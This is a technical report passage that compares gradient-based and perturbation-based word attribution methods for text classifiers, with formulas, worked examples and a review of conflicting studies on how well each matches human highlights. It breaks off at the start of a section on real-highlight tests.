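# Gradient-based and perturbation-based attributions: why studies disagree on which matches human highlights better

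## What the two kinds of method compute and how they are compared with human highlights

An attribution method scores each word of a text by how much it influenced a classifier's decision, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. Developers use the scores to check whether the classifier relies on sensible words. Most methods are either gradient-based or perturbation-based. Gradient-based methods use the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to its input, while perturbation-based methods alter or remove words and measure how the output changes.

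Researchers often judge the scores by comparing them with human highlights, the words that people mark as the reasons for a label. The published results conflict. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) favoured gradient-based methods in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, while Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) favoured perturbation-based ones in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) compared the two results in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* and attributed the conflict to differences in task, data and model, and to the lack of a standard way to run the comparison.

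### From a text to a score for a class

A neural classifier needs text converted into numbers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or, for rarer words, pieces of words. Each token gets an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned during training. In the base version of BERT, the pre-trained language model used in most of the studies on this question, an embedding has 768 numbers. Below, $x$ is the whole text, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $e_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in that embedding.

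The model computes one raw score per class from the embeddings, then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Below, $f(x)$ is the raw score or probability for one chosen class. The choice of class matters because a word can count for one class and against another. Atanasova and colleagues compute word scores for every class, but they compare human highlights with the word scores for the correct class, even when the model picked a different one. This fits the human highlights, since annotators give reasons for the correct label.

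### Gradient-based methods

The simplest attribution is the plain gradient, which papers also call Saliency or Vanilla Gradient:

$$g_{ik} = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

The derivative measures how fast the output would change if the number $e_{ik}$ changed slightly. A token in BERT has 768 such derivatives, so an aggregation step reduces them to a single score, usually by taking the mean or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The version of the method in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) takes the absolute value of every derivative, which keeps the size of the influence but drops its direction.

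Input × gradient multiplies each input number by its derivative, $e_{ik}\, g_{ik}$. The idea comes from linear models, where people measure a feature's contribution by multiplying its coefficient by its value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network.

They also show where this fails. The one-input network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both the plain gradient and input × gradient assign the input zero attribution, although setting $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. The same can happen to a word in a text that the classifier labels with very high confidence.

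Integrated Gradients, the remedy of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ik} = (e_{ik} - e'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial e_{ik}}\, d\alpha$$

In the tiny network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, the full change in output. This holds in general. The scores always sum to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline,

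$$\sum_{i,k} \mathrm{IG}_{ik} = f(x) - f(x'),$$

a property called completeness. In practice software replaces the integral by a sum over a limited number of steps; Zaman and Belinkov used 50 to 100. The baseline is a choice too. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros for text, whereas Zaman and Belinkov use the embedding of the padding token, a filler that normally brings short texts up to a common length.

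Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient as it travels back through the network by letting only positive gradients pass through each ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. BERT uses a smoother function, GELU, instead of ReLU, so this should make very little difference on BERT. Zaman and Belinkov's results are consistent with this, since Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient get identical agreement with human highlights on BERT, provided that the aggregation step discards the sign.

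### Perturbation-based methods

Occlusion replaces one token at a time with a filler and records the change:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i};\, 0_i)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$, and $0_i$ is the filler in its place, such as a zero embedding or the padding token. For example, suppose a sentiment classifier gives the sentence "The film is not dull" a probability of 0.80 for the class *positive*. The method replaces each word in turn with the filler, runs the classifier again, and subtracts the new probability from 0.80.

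| Word removed | Probability of *positive* without it | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| film | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| not | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| dull | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Removing "not" turns the sentence into a complaint, so "not" gets the highest score. "Dull" comes second, because removing it leaves "The film is not", which expresses little praise. The scores add up to 1.12, more than the whole probability. Occlusion has no completeness property, and it counts the two words' joint effect once for each word.

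Real cases can be more lopsided. Attanasio and colleagues report a BERT classifier that wrongly labels "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Erasing "woman" lowers the probability of that label by 47.6 percentage points, while erasing any other word changes it by at most 1.1 points.

Shapley values deal with the double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players according to what each one adds. Here the words are the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ the output when only the words in $S$ remain and fillers take the other places. Then

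$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The formula averages each word's credit over every possible order of the words. For each order, one starts from an all-filler text, puts the words back one at a time, and credits each word with the change when it returns.

In the invented sentence, "The film is" stays in place, and the classifier is assumed to give those three words alone a probability of 0.50. Adding back "not" first lowers the probability to 0.40, and adding "dull" then raises it to 0.80. Adding back "dull" first lowers the probability to 0.10, and adding "not" then raises it to 0.80. So "not" contributes −0.10 in one order and 0.70 in the other, which averages to 0.30. "Dull" contributes 0.40 and −0.40, which averages to zero. The two averages sum to 0.30, which equals the rise from 0.50 to 0.80, so completeness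 holds here as it does for Integrated Gradients.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized Shapley values under the name SHAP. They describe a class of explanations that express a prediction as a sum of per-feature contributions, and prove that only one member has a certain set of desirable properties.

The exact calculation is hopeless for ordinary texts, since 20 words already allow about a million subsets. Two shortcuts matter for the dispute:

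- Shapley sampling draws a limited number of random orderings and averages over those. Zaman and Belinkov draw 25 per text. Atanasova and colleagues also use sampling.
- Partition SHAP arranges the tokens in a tree and computes contributions branch by branch, so that it never considers most of the subsets. According to the documentation of the SHAP software, the result is a set of Owen values, a relative of Shapley values for players who come in groups, and the running time grows with the square of the number of features if the tree is balanced. Attanasio and colleagues use this variant, and so do Kamp and colleagues.

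These shortcuts estimate different quantities. With enough samples, Shapley sampling converges to the Shapley value. Partition SHAP gives the Owen value for one tree, and a different tree can give different scores. Scores labeled "Shapley" in two results tables may therefore not be the same quantity.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model around a single prediction. It makes many versions of the text with random words blanked out, runs the classifier on each, and looks for the linear model that best reproduces the outputs:

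$$\min_{w}\; \sum_{z} \pi(z) \Big( f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i \Big)^2$$

In version $z$, $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is still there and 0 if not, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to versions close to the original. LIME can add a penalty that keeps the number of words in the linear model small. The fitted weight $w_i$ is the score of word $i$. The weights are noisy when there are few versions; Zaman and Belinkov kept the default of 50 per text. Like Atanasova and colleagues, they put LIME in its own class, "simplification-based", because it replaces the classifier with a simpler model. Kamp and colleagues count it as perturbation-based. This report does the same from here on, because all of LIME's information about the classifier comes from blanking out words.

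Sampling-and-Occlusion also varies the words around the one it scores. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, designed it because Occlusion ties the score of a word to its sentence. In their example, "not interesting", Occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score, since the phrase sounds less negative once the word is gone. To get the importance of a word on its own, they let a language model propose other neighbours for it, apply Occlusion in each new context, and average:

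$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{\hat{x}_\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \Big[ f(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - f(x_{-\{\delta,i\}};\, \hat{x}_\delta;\, 0_i) \Big]$$

The symbol $\delta$ marks the neighbouring positions, $\hat{x}_\delta$ is one sampled set of words for them, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the collection of samples. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues replaced ten neighbouring words and drew 20 samples.

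For "The film is not dull", Sampling-and-Occlusion would replace "not" with words like "very" or "rather". In most of the resulting sentences, "dull" makes a positive verdict less likely, so its score would probably be negative. For the same classifier and sentence, Occlusion gives "dull" 0.40 and its Shapley value is zero, so the term "perturbation-based" covers methods that measure rather different things.

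### Where the two families part

Most of these differences vanish on a linear classifier. Suppose that $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i \cdot e_i$, where $w_i$ is the list of weights for position $i$, and that the filler is a zero embedding. Removing token $i$ then lowers the output by $w_i \cdot e_i$, whatever the other words are. Occlusion, Shapley values and Sampling-and-Occlusion all return this number, as do Input × gradient and Integrated Gradients when their values are summed over the entries of the embedding. The plain gradient differs because it returns the weights without multiplying them by the embedding.

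Gradient-based and perturbation-based methods give different results because neural networks are not linear. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, while deleting part of the text is a large change that may produce a text unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

Integrated Gradients falls between the two kinds of method, since it covers the whole distance to the baseline but only along one line. It can disagree with Shapley values even when both are calculated exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both inputs and values of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values split it evenly, because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues consider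 the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Since both answers are calculated correctly, a difference in how well two methods agree with people need not mean that either is wrong about the classifier.

The two kinds of method also differ in how much computation they need. One backward pass through the network gives the plain gradient for all tokens, whereas Occlusion needs a separate run for each token. On BERT and short sentence pairs, Atanasova and colleagues counted roughly 12 times as many operations for Occlusion as for the plain gradient, and over 300 times as many for Shapley sampling. This is why perturbation-based results so often rest on small numbers of samples.

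### Human highlights

To collect highlights, researchers show annotators a text with its label and ask them to mark the words that justify the label. Each word gets a 1 if marked and a 0 if not. If several people mark the same text, researchers can also score each word by the share of annotators who marked it, as Kamp and colleagues do with three annotators per text. A model's tokenizer may split a highlighted word into pieces. In that case *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a software library that computes attributions and scores them against highlights, counts every piece as highlighted.

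Four English datasets come up repeatedly.

e-SNLI contains pairs of short sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. If one sentence has an adult who "holds a stick" and the other an adult who is "empty-handed", those words are the reason for the label *contradiction*. Kamp and colleagues report 6,325 annotators, who marked four tokens on average, give or take three, in pairs of about 21 tokens.

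The Movie Reviews dataset contains 2,000 film reviews, each with a positive or negative label and highlighted phrases. Atanasova and colleagues list the dataset as IMDB in their results tables. The reviews in their test set average 835 tokens, of which annotators marked 56.

Tweet Sentiment Extraction contains about 27,000 tweets labeled positive, negative or neutral. The tweets average about 20 tokens each, and the highlights cover almost half of the tokens.

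HateXplain has 20,148 texts. Annotators labelled each text as hateful, offensive, normal or undecided, and recorded the group it targets. Only the hateful and offensive texts have word-level highlights.

Some claims about agreement with people rest on other kinds of evidence. For example, in their study of misogyny detection, Attanasio and colleagues compared the attribution scores with their own expectations as readers.

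Agreement with highlights measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people take to be the reasons. A separate property, faithfulness, is how well the explanation reflects what the model actually used. Researchers usually test faithfulness without human judgments. Atanasova and colleagues, for example, mask the highest-scored 10% of the tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and record how quickly the classifier's performance drops. A fast drop suggests that the classifier depends on the tokens with the highest scores.

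The two properties can conflict. A faithful explanation of the classifier that labeled "You are a smart woman" as misogyny must rank "woman" highest. No careful reader would highlight that word, because nothing in the sentence justifies the label. Conversely, an attribution method could match annotators' highlights by scoring obvious sentiment words highly in every review, whether or not the classifier used them. Atanasova and colleagues found that a high score on one property did not guarantee a high score on the other, and they treat the two as separate.

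### Measures of agreement

An attribution method scores words, while an annotator highlights a set of them, so comparing the two requires a rule. All the usual rules build on precision and recall. For the $r$ highest-scored words, precision, $P_r$, is the share of them that people highlighted, and recall, $R_r$, is the share of all highlighted words that they include.

Average precision runs down the whole ranking and weights the precision at each rank by the gain in recall there:

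$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_{r} (R_r - R_{r-1})\, P_r$$

Recall rises only at highlighted words, and by the same amount each time. If the ranking has no ties, average precision is therefore the mean of the precisions at the ranks of the highlighted words.

Suppose an annotator highlights "not" and "dull" in the invented sentence. Occlusion ranks those two words first and second. The precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/2 at rank 2, so the average precision is 1, a perfect match. For the Shapley values, assume that "The", "film" and "is" add their small amounts regardless of context, which makes their Shapley values equal to their Occlusion scores. The ranking is then "not" (0.30), "film" (0.02), "is" (0.01), "dull" (0.00), "The" (−0.01). The highlighted words sit at ranks 1 and 4, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and

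$$\mathrm{AP} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{4}\right) = 0.75.$$

Occlusion matches the human highlights better here because the annotator marked both halves of a phrase that works as a unit, and Occlusion gives full credit to both. This does not show that Occlusion describes the classifier better.

Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of the average precision $\mathrm{AP}_m$ over all $M$ texts, $\mathrm{MAP} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{AP}_m$. Atanasova et al. and Zaman and Belinkov both report it.

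The area under the precision-recall curve is closely related to average precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible cut-off. Average precision adds up rectangles under it, while some software joins the points with straight lines, which gives 0.71 instead of 0.75 for the Shapley ranking above. Both versions depend only on the order of the words, so the size of the gaps between their scores has no effect.

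Token-level F1 and intersection-over-union need a definite set of words from the attribution method, usually the top-k, the $k$ words with the highest scores. Call this set $A$ and the highlighted set $H$. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A \cup H|},$$

where $P$ and $R$ are the precision and recall of $A$. With $k = 2$, the Shapley ranking selects "not" and "film". One of the two is right, and one of the two highlighted words is missing, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The sets share one word out of three in total, which makes the intersection-over-union 1/3. For a single text the two measures carry the same information, since $\mathrm{IoU} = F_1/(2 - F_1)$, and they can only rank methods differently after averaging over many texts. The ferret library sets $k$ to the average number of highlighted words in the dataset and admits only words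 with a positive score.

These numbers mean little without a chance level to compare them with. When Atanasova and colleagues gave words random scores, the MAP was 0.08 on Movie Reviews, 0.30 on e-SNLI and 0.57 on Tweet Sentiment Extraction. It was higher on datasets where annotators had highlighted a larger share of the words (about 7%, 19% and 49%, respectively). A MAP of 0.60 is therefore twice the chance level on e-SNLI but only 0.03 above it on Tweet Sentiment Extraction.

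## The finding that gradient methods agree better with people

Much of the case for gradient-based methods rests on a study by Atanasova and colleagues, which varied the kind of attribution method, the task and the classifier's architecture. They argued that a thorough comparison should vary all three, and that earlier studies had usually varied at most two.

### The design

Atanasova and colleagues trained classifiers on e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and Tweet Sentiment Extraction. For each dataset, they used BERT and two older kinds of network: a CNN, which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words, and an LSTM, which processes a text word by word. They trained each network five times from different random starting points, for a total of 45 classifiers. BERT was the most accurate on every dataset.

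They then applied six attribution methods to each classifier: the plain gradient, input × gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Occlusion, Shapley sampling and LIME. All six scored the words for the correct label, and they used MAP to measure how well the scores agreed with human highlights. The test sets contained 9,824 sentence pairs, 2,748 tweets and 199 film reviews.

MAP avoids the need to choose a number of top words, a choice that could favour one method over another. The five training runs show how much a score varies when only the classifier's random starting point changes.

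### The results on BERT

The table gives the MAP for BERT, averaged over the five training runs. The gradient-based rows aggregate with the L2 norm. With the mean instead, input × gradient falls below every perturbation-based method on e-SNLI.

| Method | Kind | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | gradient | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Guided Backpropagation | gradient | 0.615 | 0.189 | 0.726 |
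| Plain gradient | gradient | 0.615 | 0.188 | 0.726 |
| Occlusion | perturbation | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| Shapley sampling | perturbation | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| LIME | perturbation | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Random scores | none | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

On e-SNLI, where the evidence is clearest, even the weakest gradient-based method beats the best perturbation-based one by 0.078. The standard deviation over the five runs is at most 0.014 for any method, so random variation in training cannot explain the gap.

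On Movie Reviews the gradient-based methods also take the top three places, but by smaller margins. Input × gradient leads Shapley sampling by 0.025 and the plain gradient leads it by 0.020. These gaps are still several times the standard deviations, which are 0.006 or less. However, the standard deviations only reflect differences between training runs, not which reviews were in the test set, and with 199 reviews that could matter.

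Occlusion does badly on the reviews, at only 0.012 above random scores. This is probably because a review of more than 800 tokens usually repeats its point many times, so removing a single word barely changes the classifier's output. Shapley sampling, which also measures a word's effect when many others are missing, has a MAP almost twice as high as occlusion's.

On the tweets, input × gradient still comes first, but LIME comes second, 0.019 ahead of the plain gradient. The plain gradient is only 0.010 ahead of Shapley sampling, which is less than the plain gradient's standard deviation of 0.014. Atanasova and colleagues write that input × gradient does best on BERT, followed by the other gradient-based methods with the L2 norm. That is right for e-SNLI and Movie Reviews but wrong for the tweets, where only input × gradient has a clear lead.

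Two of the table's three gradient-based rows also provide almost the same evidence. Guided Backpropagation is nearly the same method as the plain gradient on BERT, and the two rows never differ by more than 0.001, so the study effectively compared two gradient-based methods with three perturbation-based ones. It did not include Integrated Gradients, which many later studies use to represent gradient-based methods, so it provides no direct evidence about that method.

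### The headline covers more than agreement with people

The paper's main conclusion is that gradient-based explanations "perform best across tasks and model architectures". Readers could easily take this as a statement about human highlights, but it refers to an average over five properties. Agreement with highlights is one of them, and faithfulness is another. The other three are:

- Confidence indication: how well the word scores predict the classifier's confidence in its answer.
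- Rationale consistency: whether two classifiers that process a text in a similar way, judging by their internal activations, also get similar word scores for it.
- Dataset consistency: whether two texts that one classifier processes in a similar way get similar word scores.

Atanasova and colleagues rescaled each property from 0 to 1 and averaged the results. By this measure, a gradient-based method ranked first or second in all nine combinations of dataset and architecture.

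Methods can rank very differently on the average than on agreement with people. For BERT on e-SNLI, LIME has the highest average (0.809, against 0.796 for input × gradient), yet it agrees with human highlights less than any other method in the table above. On Movie Reviews, random scores have an average of 0.517, above Shapley sampling (0.481) and Occlusion (0.323), although both of these methods agree with people better than random scores do. The MAP scores in the paper's appendix are therefore the right evidence on human agreement, and they favour gradients, though less uniformly than the headline might suggest.

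Perturbation-based methods did perform better on confidence indication. Atanasova and colleagues expected this because these methods compute their scores from changes in the classifier's confidence.

### Reasons and costs

Atanasova and colleagues do not explain why gradients should match human highlights better than perturbations do. The only mechanism they suggest is that averaging hundreds of derivatives smooths out the differences between tokens, whereas the L2 norm amplifies large values. This would explain why the L2 norm beats the mean, but not why gradients with the L2 norm beat Occlusion.

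Their case for gradients is instead practical. According to their summary, Shapley sampling, LIME and Occlusion take considerably longer to compute and do worse on every property except confidence indication. The difference in computation grows with the length of the text, because a longer text has more words to remove and each run of the classifier takes more computation. On Movie Reviews with BERT, Occlusion needed about 120 times as many operations as the plain gradient, LIME about 750 times, and Shapley sampling about 4,500 times.

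The amount of computation may also affect the agreement scores. Too few random samples make the rankings from LIME and Shapley sampling noisy, which tends to lower the MAP. LIME's operation counts are consistent with this. On e-SNLI, LIME used only about four times as many operations as the plain gradient and came last of the six methods. On the tweets, which are shorter, it used over 500 times as many and came second. The number of samples probably differed between the two datasets, so LIME's poor result on e-SNLI may partly reflect too few samples. But sampling noise cannot fully explain the gradients' advantage on e-SNLI, because Occlusion involves no sampling and also scores clearly below them there.

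### A near-replication on e-SNLI

Zaman and Belinkov repeated the e-SNLI comparison with BERT and MAP, adding Integrated Gradients. They trained two classifiers from different random starting points and took a third from TextAttack, a public software library. In their main setting, they computed attributions for the label the classifier predicted, whereas Atanasova and colleagues had always used the correct label.

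The results are very close to the earlier ones. With the L2 norm, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.653, input × gradient 0.651 and Integrated Gradients 0.633. Occlusion scored 0.547, Shapley sampling 0.522 and LIME 0.407. The perturbation-based methods ranked in the same order as before. Input × gradient lost its small lead over the plain gradient, so that earlier finding does not seem robust. Integrated Gradients was the weakest gradient-based method with the L2 norm, but it still scored 0.086 higher than Occlusion.

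Zaman and Belinkov also tried explaining the loss, which measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label. The plain gradient's score barely changed, at 0.655, while Occlusion fell to 0.476 and Shapley sampling to 0.460. The plain gradient's lead over Occlusion grew from 0.106 to 0.179. Integrated Gradients dropped to 0.599 but stayed ahead of every perturbation-based method.

They concluded that gradient-based methods usually give more plausible explanations than perturbation-based ones. Two sets of separately trained classifiers now support this for BERT on e-SNLI, with the L2 norm and MAP, so the result is unlikely to be an accident. The replication cannot show that it holds for other tasks, and Zaman and Belinkov warn that their conclusions might not carry over.

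The researchers also used the plain gradient to create highlights for sentence pairs that had none from humans. They marked every word whose score exceeded a threshold and asked annotators to check a sample. On 30 English pairs, the F1 between the automatic highlights and the annotators' corrected version was 0.79. This result is encouraging but probably overstates the agreement, because people who correct existing highlights may leave doubtful words as they are. The annotators also did not check any highlights from a perturbation-based method for comparison.

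### Hate speech, with Integrated Gradients against SHAP

A more recent paper, *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, covers a different task. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) used the HateXplain dataset to study whether explanations match human highlights equally well for posts about different groups of people. Their tables also allow a comparison of Integrated Gradients and SHAP, because they ran both on the same classifiers, though they weren't trying to find out which attribution method is better.

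Talukdar and colleagues explained three classifiers: BERT, RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT with improved pre-training), and ADV-RoBERTa. ADV-RoBERTa is a RoBERTa model also trained to predict which words people highlighted and to remove information about the targeted group from its internal representation of the post. For each post, the researchers set negative word scores to zero and computed the area under the precision-recall curve. They also computed the intersection-over-union, counting a word as selected if its score was at least the median for the post.

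| Classifier | Area, Integrated Gradients | Area, SHAP | Overlap, Integrated Gradients | Overlap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| ADV-RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Integrated Gradients is ahead in every row on both measures, although its lead in overlap is only 0.02 to 0.03. Its lead in area is large compared with the differences between groups. For BERT, the lowest agreement under Integrated Gradients, 0.47 for posts about refugees, is higher than the highest under SHAP, 0.45 for posts about Arabs. The same holds for the other two classifiers.

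Integrated Gradients also keeps its lead over SHAP when the training changes. When Talukdar and colleagues taught RoBERTa to predict human highlights, without the other addition, the area rose from 0.55 to 0.58 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.47 to 0.50 for SHAP, so the gap stayed at 0.08. The gap therefore does not seem to depend on how well the classifier has learned to pick out the words that people highlight.

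This finding calls for caution, partly because the study tests only one method of each kind and so cannot show how the plain gradient or Occlusion would have done. The main results have no random baseline, so it is hard to judge how far 0.43 is above chance. Talukdar and colleagues define SHAP by the exact Shapley formula, but their scores must come from an approximation, whose quality could affect the gap between the two methods. Their figures are also not fully consistent. RoBERTa with ordinary training has an accuracy of 0.69 in one table and 0.75 in another, although its agreement scores differ by only 0.01 between the same two sets of results.

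Even so, the study extends the evidence for gradients to another task, another gradient-based method and another measure of agreement. Its authors also had no obvious stake in which attribution method matched human highlights better.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) also supports this finding, but with much weaker evidence. It compares attribution methods on sentiment classification and reports that Integrated Gradients consistently picked out words such as adjectives and negations, while SHAP often looked noisy at the level of single tokens. This judgement comes from looking at visualisations of the scores, without comparing them to highlights that annotators made independently, so it adds little to the numbers from e-SNLI and HateXplain.

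## The finding that perturbation methods agree better with people

The best-known evidence for perturbation-based methods comes from Attanasio and colleagues, who explained the decisions of misogyny classifiers with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion. They recommended the last two, writing in the abstract that "only two algorithms provide faithful explanations aligned with human expectations". They called the outputs of the gradient-based methods inconsistent.

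### The case for SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion

Attanasio and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on 4,000 English tweets and another on 5,000 Italian tweets, both from public competitions in detecting misogyny. On 1,000 test tweets each, the English classifier reached an F1 score of 69% and the Italian one 80%, averaged over the two classes. The English classifier has a false-positive rate of 49%, so anyone who uses it for moderation would want to know which words cause the false positives.

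The scores below are for the class *misogynous*, so a positive score means a word pushes the classifier toward that label. Attanasio and colleagues divided each method's scores for a text by the sum of their absolute values, which puts the four methods on a common scale.

Their most convincing evidence comes from pairs of nearly identical sentences. The English classifier gives "Ann is in the kitchen" a 0.53 probability of being misogynous, but "David is in the kitchen" only 0.14. SHAP gives "Ann" a score of 0.27 and "David" −0.29, and Sampling-and-Occlusion gives them 0.28 and −0.25. Both methods clearly show that the woman's name counts toward misogyny and the man's counts against it. The plain gradient hides this difference by giving the names similar scores, 0.25 and 0.19. Integrated Gradients gives them −0.15 and −0.36, so both names seem to count against misogyny.

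The second pair is Italian. A vulgar remark about a woman follows a two-word interjection that Italians use much like "holy shit". The classifier puts the probability of misogyny at 0.03 with the full interjection and 0.97 when the interjection's first word is removed. SHAP gives that word −0.69 and Sampling-and-Occlusion gives it −0.56, so both identify the word that makes the classifier miss the insult. Integrated Gradients also gets the direction right, with −0.25. The plain gradient gives the word the highest score in the sentence, but the score is positive, which wrongly implies that the word supports the misogyny label.

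Attanasio and colleagues also checked one of their observations on the whole test set. In a tweet that insults a boy, the explanations attributed a false positive to a vulgar word. Among all test tweets with this word, the false-positive rate was 93%, almost twice the overall rate. The explanations had therefore revealed a real fault in the classifier, although the plain gradient had also given the word its highest score.

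For finding a classifier's mistakes, this is a reasonable case for SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion. It is much weaker as evidence about agreement with people.

### How the researchers judged plausibility

Attanasio and colleagues state in a footnote that they judged plausibility by their own expectations. They inspected the word scores for a few texts and decided whether the scores made sense, but they collected no highlights from annotators and computed no agreement score. The paper prints scores for two tweets, reworded for privacy, and five invented sentences. They left a systematic evaluation with human annotators to future work.

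Some later descriptions make the evidence sound stronger. *Dissecting Deep Language Models* (Attanasio, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, calls part of the study qualitative but bases its recommendation of SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion on "quantitative results". The numbers in that chapter are word scores, changes in probability after erasing a word, and the classifiers' error rates, none of which measures agreement with people. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer, 2024) says that "plausibility and faithfulness metrics" had shown the weakness of gradients, but the original study used no plausibility metric.

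The word "plausible" also had an unusual meaning here. The classifiers got four of the seven texts wrong. For some of these, the authors called an explanation plausible because it pointed to a bias that earlier research had found, such as a tendency to treat the word "woman" as a sign of misogyny. Human highlights mark reasons for the correct label, and "woman" gives little reason to label "You are a smart woman" *not misogynous*.

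This difference could reverse a method's result. If Attanasio and colleagues had explained the correct label, as Atanasova and colleagues did, SHAP's scores would only have changed sign, because the two labels' probabilities add up to one. "Woman" would then have dropped from first place to last. The same SHAP explanation is therefore excellent for exposing the bias but useless for finding reasons for the correct label.

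### What the printed scores show

The paper's opening example is the sentence "You are a smart woman". The last column of the table shows how many percentage points the probability of misogyny changes when the word is erased.

| Word | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Sampling-and-Occlusion | Change after erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.1 |
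| are | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.1 |
| a | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0 |
| smart | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| woman | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 | −47.6 |

The plain gradient, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion all rank "woman" first. If an annotator had marked only that word, all three would have an average precision of 1. Integrated Gradients ranks it fourth of five, so its average precision would be 0.25.

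The plain gradient does as well as SHAP by rank, but its scores have less contrast. It scores "smart" only 0.02 below "woman", even though erasing "smart" changes almost nothing. In a coloured display the two words would look equally important, while SHAP would show one strongly coloured word. All 39 plain-gradient scores in the paper are also positive, so the software evidently took absolute values, which removed the sign.

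The other examples follow the same pattern. The classifiers labelled five of the seven texts as misogynous, rightly or wrongly. The next table shows where each method ranks the token whose removal most lowers the probability of misogyny.

| Text | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Sampling-and-Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a smart woman" | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| "Ann is in the kitchen" | 1 | 3 | 1 (tied) | 1 |
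| Tweet that insults a boy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tweet with several slurs | 1 | 4 (tied) | 1 | 1 |
| Italian remark, shortened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The plain gradient and Sampling-and-Occlusion rank the decisive token first every time. SHAP fails to do so once, when it ranks the first half of a split-up insult above the second, though both halves belong to the same word. Only Integrated Gradients does badly. Results below the top rank are mixed. In the tweet with several slurs, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion rank the three slurs above everything else, whereas the plain gradient ranks the third slur level with "you". In the sentence about Ann, the plain gradient ranks "kitchen" second, which fits the stereotype, and Sampling-and-Occlusion ranks it below "the".

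Five texts are too few to prove anything about the methods in general, but they do show that the paper's negative conclusion about gradient-based methods as a group is too broad, because the two it tests fail in different ways. The plain gradient highlights the right words but without sign or contrast, while Integrated Gradients gives signs that often make no sense.

The scores for the tweet with several slurs suggest a reason for this. The classifier rates the tweet as misogynous with a probability of 0.90, yet Integrated Gradients gives every token a negative score. The scores should sum to the classifier's output for the tweet minus its output for the baseline, which is meant to be neutral. If the calculation was exact, the classifier must have scored the baseline as more misogynous than the tweet. The negative scores would then be correct, but they wouldn't help explain why the classifier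 rated the tweet as misogynous. The other possibility is that the calculation was inexact. In either case, the problem may be how the researchers set up Integrated Gradients for the English classifier, and another baseline might have given sensible scores.

### The same group's test with real highlights

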